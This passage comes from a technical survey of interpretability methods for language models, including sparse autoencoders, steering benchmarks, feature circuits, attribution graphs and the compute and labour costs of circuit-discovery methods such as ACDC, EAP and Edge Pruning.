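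The comparison is probably biased in favor of SAEs, because "neurons" here include individual coordinates of the residual stream and of component outputs. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that coordinates of MLP outputs are much worse nodes than hidden neurons. *Circuit Tracing* makes a fairer comparison. It kept only the strong activations of hidden neurons, which are easier to interpret than weak ones, and learned features still did better on two automated measures of interpretability.

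A readable feature may not match a variable that the model uses. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, SAE features were no better than single dimensions at isolating such variables. The experiments on biased representations suggest that an SAE can also miss features that take up little of the vector.

### Directions from labelled examples

One can instead choose a concept first and look for its direction. The simplest method collects texts that contain the concept and texts that don't, and subtracts their average activation vectors:

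w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

This difference in means, called an average contrast vector, includes everything that differs between the two sets. If the texts about the Golden Gate Bridge are also mostly about travel, the vector will mix the bridge with travel.

A linear probe instead learns w by adjusting it until h · w, squeezed to lie between 0 and 1, is close to 1 for one set and close to 0 for the other. A probe can ignore differences that don't help it classify, but the direction that best separates two sets isn't always the direction in which the concept changes the vector. Similarly, an SAE's encoder weights detect a feature, while the direction vᵢ is what the feature adds to the vector, so researchers normally use vᵢ to represent the feature.

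Both methods produce a direction that already has a label, but they find only concepts someone thought to look for, and they need examples of each.

### Finding and steering concepts on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with these supervised methods in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. It tested two layers in each model and, for each layer, used 500 concepts from a list of SAE feature descriptions. Each concept had a training set of 144 examples. Half were responses that another language model had written to include the concept, and half were ordinary responses from the Gemma model.

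One test measured whether a method could detect the concept in new text. A text's score was the highest score among its tokens. The test set included misleading examples, in which a related word appeared in a different sense.

The other test was steering, in which the researchers changed the model's activations as it answered an instruction, for example by adding a multiple of w. A language model then gave the response 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 gave 1.5, but a 0 on any of them made the final score 0, so a method couldn't do well by inserting the concept into nonsense.

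Difference in means was among the best methods for detecting a concept. For steering, asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than difference in means on both detection and steering. Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 was the only activation-based method that came close to prompting and fine-tuning on steering. It learns one direction by training it both to detect the concept and to make the model produce the desired responses.

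Because the benchmark takes its concepts from SAE descriptions, the SAE results depend on whether those descriptions are accurate. Each concept should have a matching feature, which might seem to favour SAEs, but if a feature's label is wrong, the benchmark tests the feature on a concept it doesn't represent, while the supervised methods learn that concept from examples.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore labelled the features in another way. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users had already tagged them with topics such as "baseball". A feature counted as present in a post if it was active on more than a certain fraction of the tokens. They then compared the posts where each feature was present with the posts that had each tag, using a version of the F1 score:

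F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts with both the feature and the tag, FP the number with only the feature, and FN the number with only the tag. A feature present in 80 of 100 baseball posts and 20 other posts would score 0.8. Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted the score to compare rare and common tags. They discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output and kept the 50 best feature–tag pairs.

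With these labels, SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. Part of the improvement may come from choosing a separate steering strength for each feature. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the original benchmark as using one strength for all features.

The two results are compatible because they come from different tests. Wu and colleagues tested how well an SAE handles a concept from a fixed list. Jørgensen and Hansen searched for the features with the best labels and tested those. Their result shows that an SAE contains some directions that steer well, but someone who wants a particular concept may not find it among them. Jørgensen and Hansen also needed labelled data, which removes part of SAEs' advantage over difference in means.

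Steering also gives only limited evidence about circuits. Adding a direction to the activations can make the model write about baseball even if the model doesn't rely on that direction in ordinary text. To find out whether it does, researchers have to measure the direction's effect during the task itself.

### Circuits made of SAE features

Marks and colleagues did this by treating SAE features as nodes in the computational graph. They put SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention layers and MLP blocks. They then added the error, ε, back to each SAE's reconstruction, which made the features part of the computation while keeping the model's output exactly the same. Each ε is also a node, called an error node.

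Suppose the two prompts are "The teacher" and "The teachers", and m is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's score estimates how m would change if the node took its value from the second prompt. As in Hanna and colleagues' EAP-IG, the estimate multiplies the change in the node's activation by an average gradient. The average is over ten blends of the node's activations on the two prompts, whereas EAP-IG blends the token embeddings.

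The score for an edge from feature u to feature d is

∇m(d) · ∇d(u) · (u′ − u)

where ∇m(d) is how fast m changes with d, ∇d(u) is how fast d changes with u when everything between them stays fixed, and u′ is the value of u on the second prompt. If u falls by 2, each unit of u adds 0.5 to d, and each unit of d adds 3 to m, the edge's score is −3. The researchers keep the nodes and edges whose scores are furthest from zero.

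On subject–verb agreement, 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. These counts aren't directly comparable, because some of the nodes are error nodes, each containing a whole vector that nobody can interpret. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely damaged performance. The measurements also leave out the first third of the network, because features there respond to particular words, and the test sentences used different words.

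The circuits that people read were smaller. For sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees has", Marks and colleagues interpreted an 86-node circuit in Pythia-70M. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the start and end of the clause "that the teacher sees", and the model uses them to carry the subject's number to the position before the verb. Gemma's 223-node circuit also has features that stay active throughout a plural noun phrase. This account is easier to follow than a list of heads, but both circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so most of the behaviour depended on nodes that nobody had labelled.

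Readable nodes can also reveal when one circuit combines several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues found that a faithfulness score can hide this. Marks and colleagues automatically grouped ordinary text into thousands of behaviours and built a circuit for each. One group consisted of sequences to continue, such as "Chapter 1, Chapter 2, Chapter 3". Its circuit included features that increase any number or letter by one and features that recognise a repeated pattern around a particular number.

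### Removing an unwanted cue

If people can read a circuit's features, they should be able to remove the ones that a task doesn't need. Marks and colleagues used a procedure they call SHIFT to test this on a classifier that reads a biography and predicts whether the person is a professor or a nurse. In its training data, every professor was male and every nurse female, so it could succeed by detecting gender. The researchers found the features that contributed most to the classifier's answers, 67 in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma 2 2B. They examined each one and set to zero those that seemed irrelevant to profession, 55 in Pythia and 43 in Gemma.

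The test data had equal numbers of men and women in each profession. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier chose the profession that went with the person's gender in training, so the ideal is 50%. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

| Method | Profession, Pythia | Gender, Pythia | Worst group, Pythia | Profession, Gemma | Gender, Gemma | Worst group, Gemma |
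|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Similarity to concept vectors | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| Removing neurons | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

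Retraining on the same biased data as before worked nearly as well as training on balanced data. Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect. The neuron method did much worse, even though the researchers chose its neurons using labels from the balanced data, which SHIFT never used. The neurons that contributed most to the gender cue also helped identify the profession, so removing them damaged both.

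The fourth row is a plain comparison of vectors. It measures the cosine similarity between each biography and the model's vectors for 20 words, such as "hospital" and "university", then trains a classifier on those 20 numbers. In Gemma it did better than SHIFT before retraining. Its weakness is that someone has to list words for the intended task, while SHIFT only requires a person to recognise an unwanted feature when they see it.

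SHIFT succeeds mostly because the SAE separates gender from profession and the node scores narrow more than half a million features in each model down to a few dozen. The removal did not use the edges between features.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Edges between SAE features are hard to interpret when an MLP block separates the features. The block's thousands of neurons respond to everything in the residual stream at once, so the effect of one feature on another depends on which others are active. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the block with sparse features that read its input and predict its output. The non-linear step then happens inside each feature rather than between features.

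*Circuit Tracing* uses cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If xₗ is the stream entering layer l's features, their activations aₗ and the predicted MLP output ŷₗ are

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

where Eₗ is the encoder for layer l, Dₖₗ is the decoder from layer k's features to layer l, and JumpReLU is the threshold rule that Gemma Scope uses. Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a penalty for active features.

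A replacement model uses the predicted outputs in place of the real ones. For an 18-layer model, a replacement with ten million features had the same most likely next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. The set included only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. Small errors in early layers grow as later layers build on them.

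To study one prompt, the researchers correct these errors by adding a node at each layer and position for the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. They also fix the attention weights and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps at their values from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because the error nodes supply what the predictions missed.

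With these parts fixed, everything between two features is linear. The edge from feature s to feature t is

A = aₛ · w

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the total weight of the linear routes from s to t. The input to t is the sum of its incoming edges. If t receives 3 and −1 from two features and 0.5 from an error node, its input is 2.5, and it is active if its threshold is below that. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one has to stop.

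An attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To prune it, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the influence of a node is the total strength of its paths to the output. Removing the nodes with little influence typically leaves a tenth of the original nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes.

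People then interpret the remaining features and group similar ones. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path from the Dallas features to the answer.

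### Checking the graphs by intervention

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so researchers test its predictions in the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker and the model output other state capitals. The features for saying a capital hardly changed, as the graph predicted. Replacing the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland changed the answer to "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues had labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects.

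Changes in the output are the most convincing evidence from intervention tests. The interventions hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so any effect on features before that layer will match the graph automatically.

The predictions are less accurate in detail. For "36+59=", the graph in *Circuit Tracing* has one route for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as though the model had added 9 and 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Across many pairs of features, the influence predicted by the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. When the researchers changed the activations in both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the models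 diverged more with each further layer.

The graphs can uncover steps that nobody specified in advance. Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and changing them there changed the ending. Finding this with contrast vectors would have required someone to suspect it and collect vectors at the line break.

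Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are among those successes. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems.

### Why many graphs explain little

Fixing the attention weights is a major limitation of attribution graphs. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph links the first "Sally" directly to the answer, but it doesn't show that a head attended there because the word before it was "Aunt". On IOI, the graph would probably link "Mary" to the output and similarly leave out the repeated name that directs the attention. Path patching and ACC++ are better suited to such tasks, since both can trace what determines where a head attends.

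Error nodes can also hide most of a computation. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why Haiku refused.

The features may also be too specific. *Circuit Tracing* describes twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". No single feature was active on all of them, and larger dictionaries produced even narrower features. People can group related features by hand, but then the final diagram is simple partly because of their choices. People also mislabel features. From text examples alone, the researchers thought one feature represented sums ending in 5. They discovered only by looking at a full set of addition problems that it responded to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9.

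A graph of active features also leaves out any feature that matters because it is inactive. Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, and focusing on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. They expect many circuit analyses to need such pairs.

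### Links based on weights and on co-activation

A single graph of features that applies to all prompts would be useful. Multiplying what one feature writes by what a later feature reads gives a fixed weight between them, like the virtual weights that Elhage and colleagues calculated between layers. But because millions of features share one residual stream, many pairs have large weights by accident. The weight between two features has no effect if they are never active on the same text.

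*Circuit Tracing* filters these out by combining each weight with a measure of how the features occur together:

V · E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the earlier and later feature, and E is the average over a large sample of text. Two features that are never active together score 0, even if the weight between them is 4. Two features with a weight of 0.5 between them score 1 if the earlier feature's activation averages 2 when each position in the text is weighted by the later feature's activation.

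For a feature that promotes the names of games, this ranking brought up many more connections that made sense. But pairs of features that are often active together can rank highly even if the weight between them is tiny. The score also misses suppression. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together, so the pair scores 0 despite the strong causal link.

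### Two studies of "Copyright (C"

In the forum post *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*, David Udell tried to follow features through GPT-2 small with a separate SAE on the residual stream at each layer. He studied the prompt "Copyright (C", which the model completes with a closing parenthesis 82.3% of the time. He set each feature to zero in turn, recorded how the features in the next layer changed, and kept only the strongest effects.

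The features formed four chains, and within each chain the meaning stayed mostly the same from one layer to the next. One chain was about being inside parentheses, two were about words beginning with C, and one was about acronyms. To check these interpretations, Udell removed each chain on a new prompt where it should matter. As a control, he removed the first feature in the dictionary at each of the same layers. The table shows how far the probability of the model's top token fell, in percentage points.

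| Chain | New prompt | Preferred token | Probability before | Fall, chain removed | Fall, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parentheses | "In a Lisp dialect, every expression begins with ( and ends with" | ")" | 42.2% | 42.2 | 3.0 |
| C-words, first chain | "According to a new report from C" | "NET" | 14.9% | 14.9 | 14.8 |
| C-words, second chain | "According to a new report from C" | "NET" | 14.9% | 14.9 | 14.9 |
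| Acronyms | "Foreign Direct Investment (F" | "DI" | 99.9% | 80.7 | 1.5 |

The results support the labels for parentheses and acronyms. For the C-words, the control lowered the preferred token's probability as much as removing the chains did. The first chain's label has some further support, because removing that chain made a full stop 29.2 points more likely, as if the model no longer treated "C" as the start of a word. Removing the second chain mostly made other continuations of "C" more likely, such as "rain" for "Crain", so its label is doubtful.

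The chains also failed as a complete explanation. When Udell removed every other feature, the output became meaningless, and he concluded that the strongest version of his hypothesis, in which the chains are the whole circuit, must be false. The test was severe because the residual stream is a complete cut between earlier and later layers, so the later layers got nearly all their information from the features that remained. Still, the result means that the readable chains depend on many features outside them.

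In a later project, Udell and others replaced the ablations with gradient scores like those of Marks and colleagues, and included attention layers and MLP blocks. For each of five prompts, they looked at the most important feature just before the output. For "Copyright (C" this feature promoted closing parentheses, and for "To be or not to be, that is the" it promoted "question". On the other three prompts it didn't identify the model's top token, although for "The biggest name in basketball is Michael" it promoted surnames that go with Michael.

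Even in the two successful cases, the features further back explained little. Most had no clear meaning, and one that responded to casual exclamations was upstream of both answers. Udell and his collaborators concluded that dictionaries fitted separately to each part of the model can't be chained into full explanations, and that features probably have to span layers, as they do in a cross-layer transcoder.

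Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause. People could follow the agreement circuits from the subject to the verb, even though those circuits also used separate dictionaries. One difference is that Marks and colleagues compared singular and plural versions of each sentence, which cancels features that are equally active in both. The later project scored features on single prompts, so features that help with almost any text could rank highly. That might be why the same uninformative feature appeared behind two unrelated answers.

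### Cross-layer features on a known task

Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small. Its paper *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* studies the "greater than" task, using the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier researchers had identified MLP neurons that favour years later than the starting year. The transcoder had 589,824 features, of which 79 were active on a typical token, and it reproduced the model's next token 59% of the time.

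Goodfire took the features with the strongest effects on the ten most likely outputs and measured which years each one promoted for about 100 starting years. Many were relevant and readable. One promoted numbers from about 10 to 30, but only if the starting year was between 06 and 14. Another promoted even numbers after odd starting years. In ordinary text, that feature was most active just before the second half of a contrast, such as "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites in general.

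The features gave a less tidy picture than the earlier analysis of neurons. The most influential feature for the output "18" promoted numbers above 60 whatever the starting year, so it would favour 62 even when the starting year was 1790. In text examples, though, the same feature seemed to respond to the later of several dates. Another influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire suggests that measuring each feature alone may miss how the features work together. It also chose all the features from one prompt, which probably explains why several respond only to years near 1711.

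These results only partly fit Udell's conclusion. Cross-layer features gave readable steps near the output, but Goodfire selected its examples by hand and examined only features that act directly on the answer at the last position. It didn't test whether earlier features and edges explain how those features became active, which is where the gradient-based graphs had failed.

*Circuit Tracing* compares the two kinds of dictionary more directly. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The separate transcoders produced a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, much like the chains in "Copyright (C". The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. On a different prompt, a score that rewards complete explanations was 0.61 for the cross-layer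 graph and 0.37 for the graph built from separate transcoders.

Shorter paths are easier to read, but merging can remove steps that the model takes. In the separate transcoders, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and they then strengthened each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange. If it also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph is easier to read but less accurate.

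## Measured costs in computing and labour

The time needed to find a circuit varies enormously between methods. On the same 200 IOI prompts, one published search took 21 seconds and another took more than five hours. Some methods also require training auxiliary networks first, and nearly all need a person to prepare the experiment and interpret the result.

### Counting passes on GPT-2 small

Conmy and colleagues count 32,923 edges in GPT-2 small, 432 more than Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov do. The difference is exactly three per head, so Conmy and colleagues probably also count the links from each head's query, key and value to the head itself.

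The unit of computing here is one forward pass on one prompt. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computing, so it counts as two. The pass counts below are calculated from how each algorithm works, and the run times are published measurements.

ACDC tests one edge at a time, so it needs up to 32,923 passes per prompt, or 6.6 million for 200 prompts. It can need fewer because the search can skip edges into a node that it has already disconnected from the output. EAP takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, which equals four passes if a backward pass counts as two. By the same count, EAP-IG with five blends takes 17 passes: two to record activations, plus a forward and a backward pass for each blend. A variant called EAP-GP chooses its blends adaptively instead of along a straight line. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) report in *Circuit Discovery,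 Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that EAP-GP takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG.

The amount of computing Edge Pruning needs depends on the length of training, regardless of how many different prompts the researcher has. Bhaskar and colleagues used 3,000 steps with 32 prompts each, or 96,000 prompts in total. Each prompt needs a pass through the full model, a pass on the altered prompt, and a forward and backward pass through the partly pruned model. That makes five passes per prompt and 480,000 altogether.

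Circuit Fingerprints runs the model on two prompts and two isolated answers, and the answers add little computation because each is usually a single token. Trying all eight combinations of query, key and value in every head adds 1,152 head evaluations, eight times as many as in an ordinary pass. Heads account for only about a third of a layer's computation on short prompts, so these evaluations take less computation than three full passes. The total is under five full passes per pair, about the same as EAP. Saurez and colleagues emphasise that their method needs no gradients, but it doesn't use noticeably less computation than EAP.

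The table lists these counts alongside the times that Bhaskar and colleagues measured on one Nvidia H100 GPU, using the version of IOI with many sentence templates.

| Method | Passes for 200 prompts or pairs (arithmetic) | Time, 200 examples | Time, 400 examples | Time, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | up to 6,600,000 | 18,783 s | 40,759 s | – |
| Edge Pruning | 480,000 | 2,756 s | 2,931 s | 3,042 s |
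| EAP-IG, five blends | 3,400 | – | – | – |
| Circuit Fingerprints | under 1,000 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 800 | 21 s | 43 s | 12,260 s |

By these counts, EAP should be about 8,000 times faster than ACDC, but it was only about 900 times faster. ACDC ran up to 350 passes per second and EAP only 38, so differences in their code probably explain much of the gap. A GPU processes prompts far more efficiently in batches than one at a time.

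ACDC's running time roughly doubled when the number of examples doubled. At that rate, it would take about 118 days on 100,000 examples. EAP's running time also grew with the number of examples, so Edge Pruning would become faster than EAP at about 25,000. Few people would have a reason to use that many examples with EAP, because its circuits were no more faithful with 100,000 examples than with 200.

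EAP used the least computation but found the least faithful circuits in this experiment. With 200 examples and about 3.4% of edges kept, the KL divergence from the full model was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. Only Edge Pruning did better than choosing between the two names at random, which would give 0.69. EAP's circuits did much better in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, but that benchmark scored only the logit gap between two answers, whereas KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary.

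ACDC can be much quicker under easier conditions. Conmy and colleagues completed one IOI search in eight minutes on an older A100 GPU, using 50 prompts from a single template and one input per head instead of separate query, key and value inputs. Some of their larger searches, which kept more than 10% of the edges, took several hours.

### The cost of comparing layers

CKA takes one forward pass per input in each network, followed by some matrix multiplication. The amount of multiplication depends on which of two equivalent formulas is used. For two layers with 768 numbers each and n inputs, the formula with YᵀX takes about 3 × n × 768² multiplications. The formula that compares every pair of inputs takes about 2 × n² × 768, which grows faster as n increases.

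With 1,000 inputs, the first version of the CKA formula takes 1.8 billion multiplications. That is about the same as running one 15-token prompt through GPT-2 small, so recording the activations takes almost all of the computation. With 100,000 inputs, each table in the second version would have 10 billion entries and take 40 GB at four bytes per entry, while each table in the first version would still have only 589,824 entries.

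### From GPT-2 small to 13 billion parameters

Testing edges one at a time scales badly because larger models have more edges and each pass takes longer. CodeLlama-13B has 3,872,820 edges, 118 times as many as GPT-2 small, and about 111 times as many parameters. If the time per pass grows with the number of parameters, ACDC's five-hour search on GPT-2 small would take nearly eight years on CodeLlama-13B with one GPU.

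Each Edge Pruning run on this model took about 35 hours on 32 H100s, or 1,120 GPU-hours per circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues estimate that the whole project used about 5,000 GPU-hours. The two CodeLlama circuits they report account for 2,240 of those, so more than half of the computing went into other runs, including pilot runs to choose settings. The published run time for one search can therefore leave out much of the computing needed to get that search working.

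### Graphs of features

Feature graphs have many more possible nodes. *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* ablates features one at a time, which takes n passes per layer if each dictionary has n features. Each pass produces n effects on the next layer, so run time and memory both grow with the square of n.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) note in *circuit-tracer* that dictionaries often have at least 32 times as many features as the original vector has numbers. For GPT-2 small, a factor of 32 would give 24,576 features, with 604 million effects between one layer and the next, which would take 2.4 GB to store. Computing many of these effects is unnecessary, because setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing.

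Attribution graphs avoid this work by including only active features, and one backward pass from a node gives the direct effect of every earlier node on it. The cross-layer transcoder that Goodfire trained has 79 active features on a typical token, so a 15-token prompt would have about 1,185 feature nodes. Tracing all of them for this one prompt would take the equivalent of 2,400 forward passes, three times as much computation as running EAP on 200 pairs. Doubling the prompt's length doubles the number of passes and quadruples the number of possible edges. For this reason, users of the open-source library circuit-tracer can limit how many nodes it traces.

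These figures exclude training the transcoder. Goodfire trained its own on 100 million tokens, with 49,152 features per layer. Each feature needs 768 encoder weights, plus 768 for every layer it can write to. Over 12 layers, that comes to 3.4 billion weights, or 29 times as many as GPT-2 small has. If training used every weight for every token, it would take nearly 90 times as much computing as ACDC's upper limit for 200 prompts. Code that skips inactive features would need less. Researchers can train the transcoder once and reuse it for any prompt, whereas they have to run ACDC again for each task.

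Large dictionaries are also hard to fit in memory. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues point out that a model's transcoders are often much larger than the model. By default, circuit-tracer therefore keeps the decoders on disk and loads them onto the GPU only when needed, which lets it trace models of up to 14 billion parameters on a single GPU.

### SAEs at intervals

The feature circuits of Marks and colleagues need three SAEs per layer, or 240 for an 80-layer model. The forum post *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* proposes using only residual-stream SAEs, placed at intervals. Its experiments on Gemma 9B used four, about ten layers apart. At that spacing, an 80-layer model would need eight.

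This method is a compromise between a graph and a series of layer vectors. All information passing from earlier layers to later ones goes through the residual stream across all positions, so the features of each SAE there can serve as nodes in a coarse graph that omits the attention heads and MLP blocks between them. The researchers use gradient descent to choose which features to keep at each token position, and replace the others with their average activations at that position. They leave out error nodes, so whatever an SAE fails to reproduce is lost. Including error nodes can make a worse SAE appear to give a smaller circuit, because more of the computation passes through the uninterpretable error.

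One of the resulting circuits reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. On every task, learning which features to keep gave more faithful circuits of a given size than ranking features by integrated gradients. On a task about Python dictionaries, the gradient ranking never recovered more than half of the model's performance. For subject–verb agreement, removing a 55-feature circuit from the full model reduced the logit gap to zero, so the model depends on those features.

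The researchers also used the circuit from the dictionary task to predict a mistake. When code looks up a name that isn't a key in the dictionary, the model should predict an error message, which begins with "Traceback". But the circuit relied on features that detect repeated words, and these respond even if the earlier occurrence isn't a key. The researchers therefore wrote a prompt in which "Ethan" appeared as a value and the keys were numbers. The model gave a probability of 66% to "1", the start of an ordinary answer, and 8% to "Traceback". The mistake fits the explanation, but the numeric keys may also have confused the model. A prompt with numeric keys and no "Ethan" in the dictionary would separate the two explanations.

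The method doesn't show how or where the model computes a feature. It also requires many nodes on IOI, because a name that the model reads early and outputs at the end needs a feature in every SAE along the way, even if the layers between don't change it. The researchers chose IOI as a stress test for this reason. The method needs fewer resources partly because it doesn't explain the attention heads, which are the main subject of Wang and colleagues' circuit.

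### Preparing the experiment

ACDC automates only the patching, so people still have to choose the behaviour, prompts, score and nodes. Conmy and colleagues note that researchers usually change the prompts or nodes several times before they are satisfied with the explanation.

Writing the altered prompts can take the most work. For IOI, one can replace a name and keep the rest of the sentence. A spreadsheet of questions and answers doesn't come with an altered version of each question, and a badly chosen one may change the grammar, length or topic as well as the answer. Seth and colleagues call this difficulty the practical bottleneck that has kept most circuit research on a few standard tasks.

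Researchers also need software that can intervene on individual edges. Before ACDC, Heimersheim and Janiak proposed a circuit for how a four-layer model completes the documentation of Python functions, but they had no software that could test its edges. When Conmy and colleagues tested a 37-edge version, its average logit gap was −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model. The negative gap means that a wrong answer had a higher logit than the correct one on average. ACDC found a 98-edge circuit with a gap of 0.32. Heimersheim and Janiak had identified many of the right heads by hand, but they couldn't discover that the connections were inadequate without a way to run the circuit.

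### Reading a graph

An attribution graph takes less preparation because it needs only one prompt and no scoring rule, but someone has to label the features, group similar ones and decide which interventions would test the explanation. This takes an experienced analyst about two hours per prompt, according to a forum post relaying a remark from a Neuronpedia podcast. The estimate does not come from a timed study. At Lindsey and colleagues' success rate of about one prompt in four, each useful explanation would take about eight hours of work, if failed attempts take as long as successful ones.

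Graphs of components can also be hard to read. The circuit that Edge Pruning identified in CodeLlama for prompts with instructions has only 1,041 edges, but Bhaskar and colleagues found it hard to interpret and analysed only a small region of it.

### What the new tools take over

The circuit-tracer library takes a prompt, a model and a set of existing transcoders, then computes an attribution graph, prunes it and displays it with text examples for each feature. It can also change features while the model runs and report the effect on the output. People without programming experience can use it through Neuronpedia's website, and small models run on Google Colab, so users don't need their own GPU. But Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues leave transcoder training to other software, and users still have to interpret the features and choose the interventions.

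CircuitKIT, which Seth and colleagues released in July 2026, includes 13 algorithms for finding circuits, among them ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and RelP. The developers have tested six of these on models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and the other seven only on IOI in GPT-2. For a built-in task, finding a circuit and scoring its faithfulness takes four lines of code. The library reports six checks because changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods.

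The software also reduces the work of making prompt pairs. Users describe how their data should become prompts, and the software builds, aligns and checks the pairs. Two of the algorithms need no altered prompts. One of these, IBCircuit, instead trains a mask for 1,000 rounds by default. With 200 prompts and one forward and one backward pass per prompt in each round, that would take the equivalent of 600,000 forward passes, so it saves labour but uses more computing.

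CircuitKIT's scores show which components matter to a task, but the user still has to work out what those components do. The user also has to decide whether an automatically generated input pair isolates the right difference. The inputs in a well-formed pair can still differ in two ways, and finding a faithful circuit won't necessarily reveal this.

### The labour in vector methods

Subtracting two activation vectors takes almost no computing, but choosing which two to subtract can take as much thought as writing prompt pairs for a graph search. Ferrando and Voita's comparison years are an example. Probes and differences in means need labelled examples, such as AxBench's 144 per concept. Circuit Fingerprints needs a pair of answers that differ in the right way as well as a pair of prompts.

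The researcher also has to choose where to take the vectors. For a 15-token prompt, GPT-2 small has 195 residual-stream vectors, one for each position before the first layer and after each of the 12 layers. Patching each one separately takes only 195 passes, which is much less computation than ACDC needs. Testing whether the network uses a particular direction takes more work, because the researcher has to change that direction alone, try several strengths, and compare the effect with that of other directions. Studies that skip these checks appear to take less work, but they don't show whether the direction has anything to do with the circuit.

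The table below summarises the computing and labour involved. Pass counts are for GPT-2 small and assume 15-token prompts where the count depends on prompt length. The last column gives the largest model in the experiments described so far.

| Method | Forward passes or equivalent (arithmetic) | Auxiliary training | Work for the analyst | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | up to 32,923 per prompt | none | write pairs, choose a score and threshold, explain components | Pythia-1.4B |
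| EAP | 4 per pair | none | write pairs, choose a score and circuit size, explain components | Llama 3.1 8B |
| EAP-IG | 17 per pair | none | same as EAP | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Edge Pruning | 480,000 per search | a mask for each task | write pairs, tune training, explain components | CodeLlama-13B |
| Circuit Fingerprints | under 5 per pair | none | choose prompts and answers, explain components | OPT 1.3B |
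| CKA | 1 per input in each network | none | choose inputs and layers, find the circuit another way | 1.7 billion parameters |
| Contrast vectors | 2 per pair, plus up to 195 to patch every layer and position | none | choose the contrast and layer, test the direction | Gemma 2 9B |
| Attribution graphs | about 2,400 per prompt | transcoders, reusable across prompts | label and group features, test the explanation; about 2 hours per prompt | 14 billion parameters (open models) |
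| SAEs at intervals | depends on length of mask training | a few SAEs, plus a mask for each task | write prompts, choose where to put SAEs, label features | Gemma 9B |
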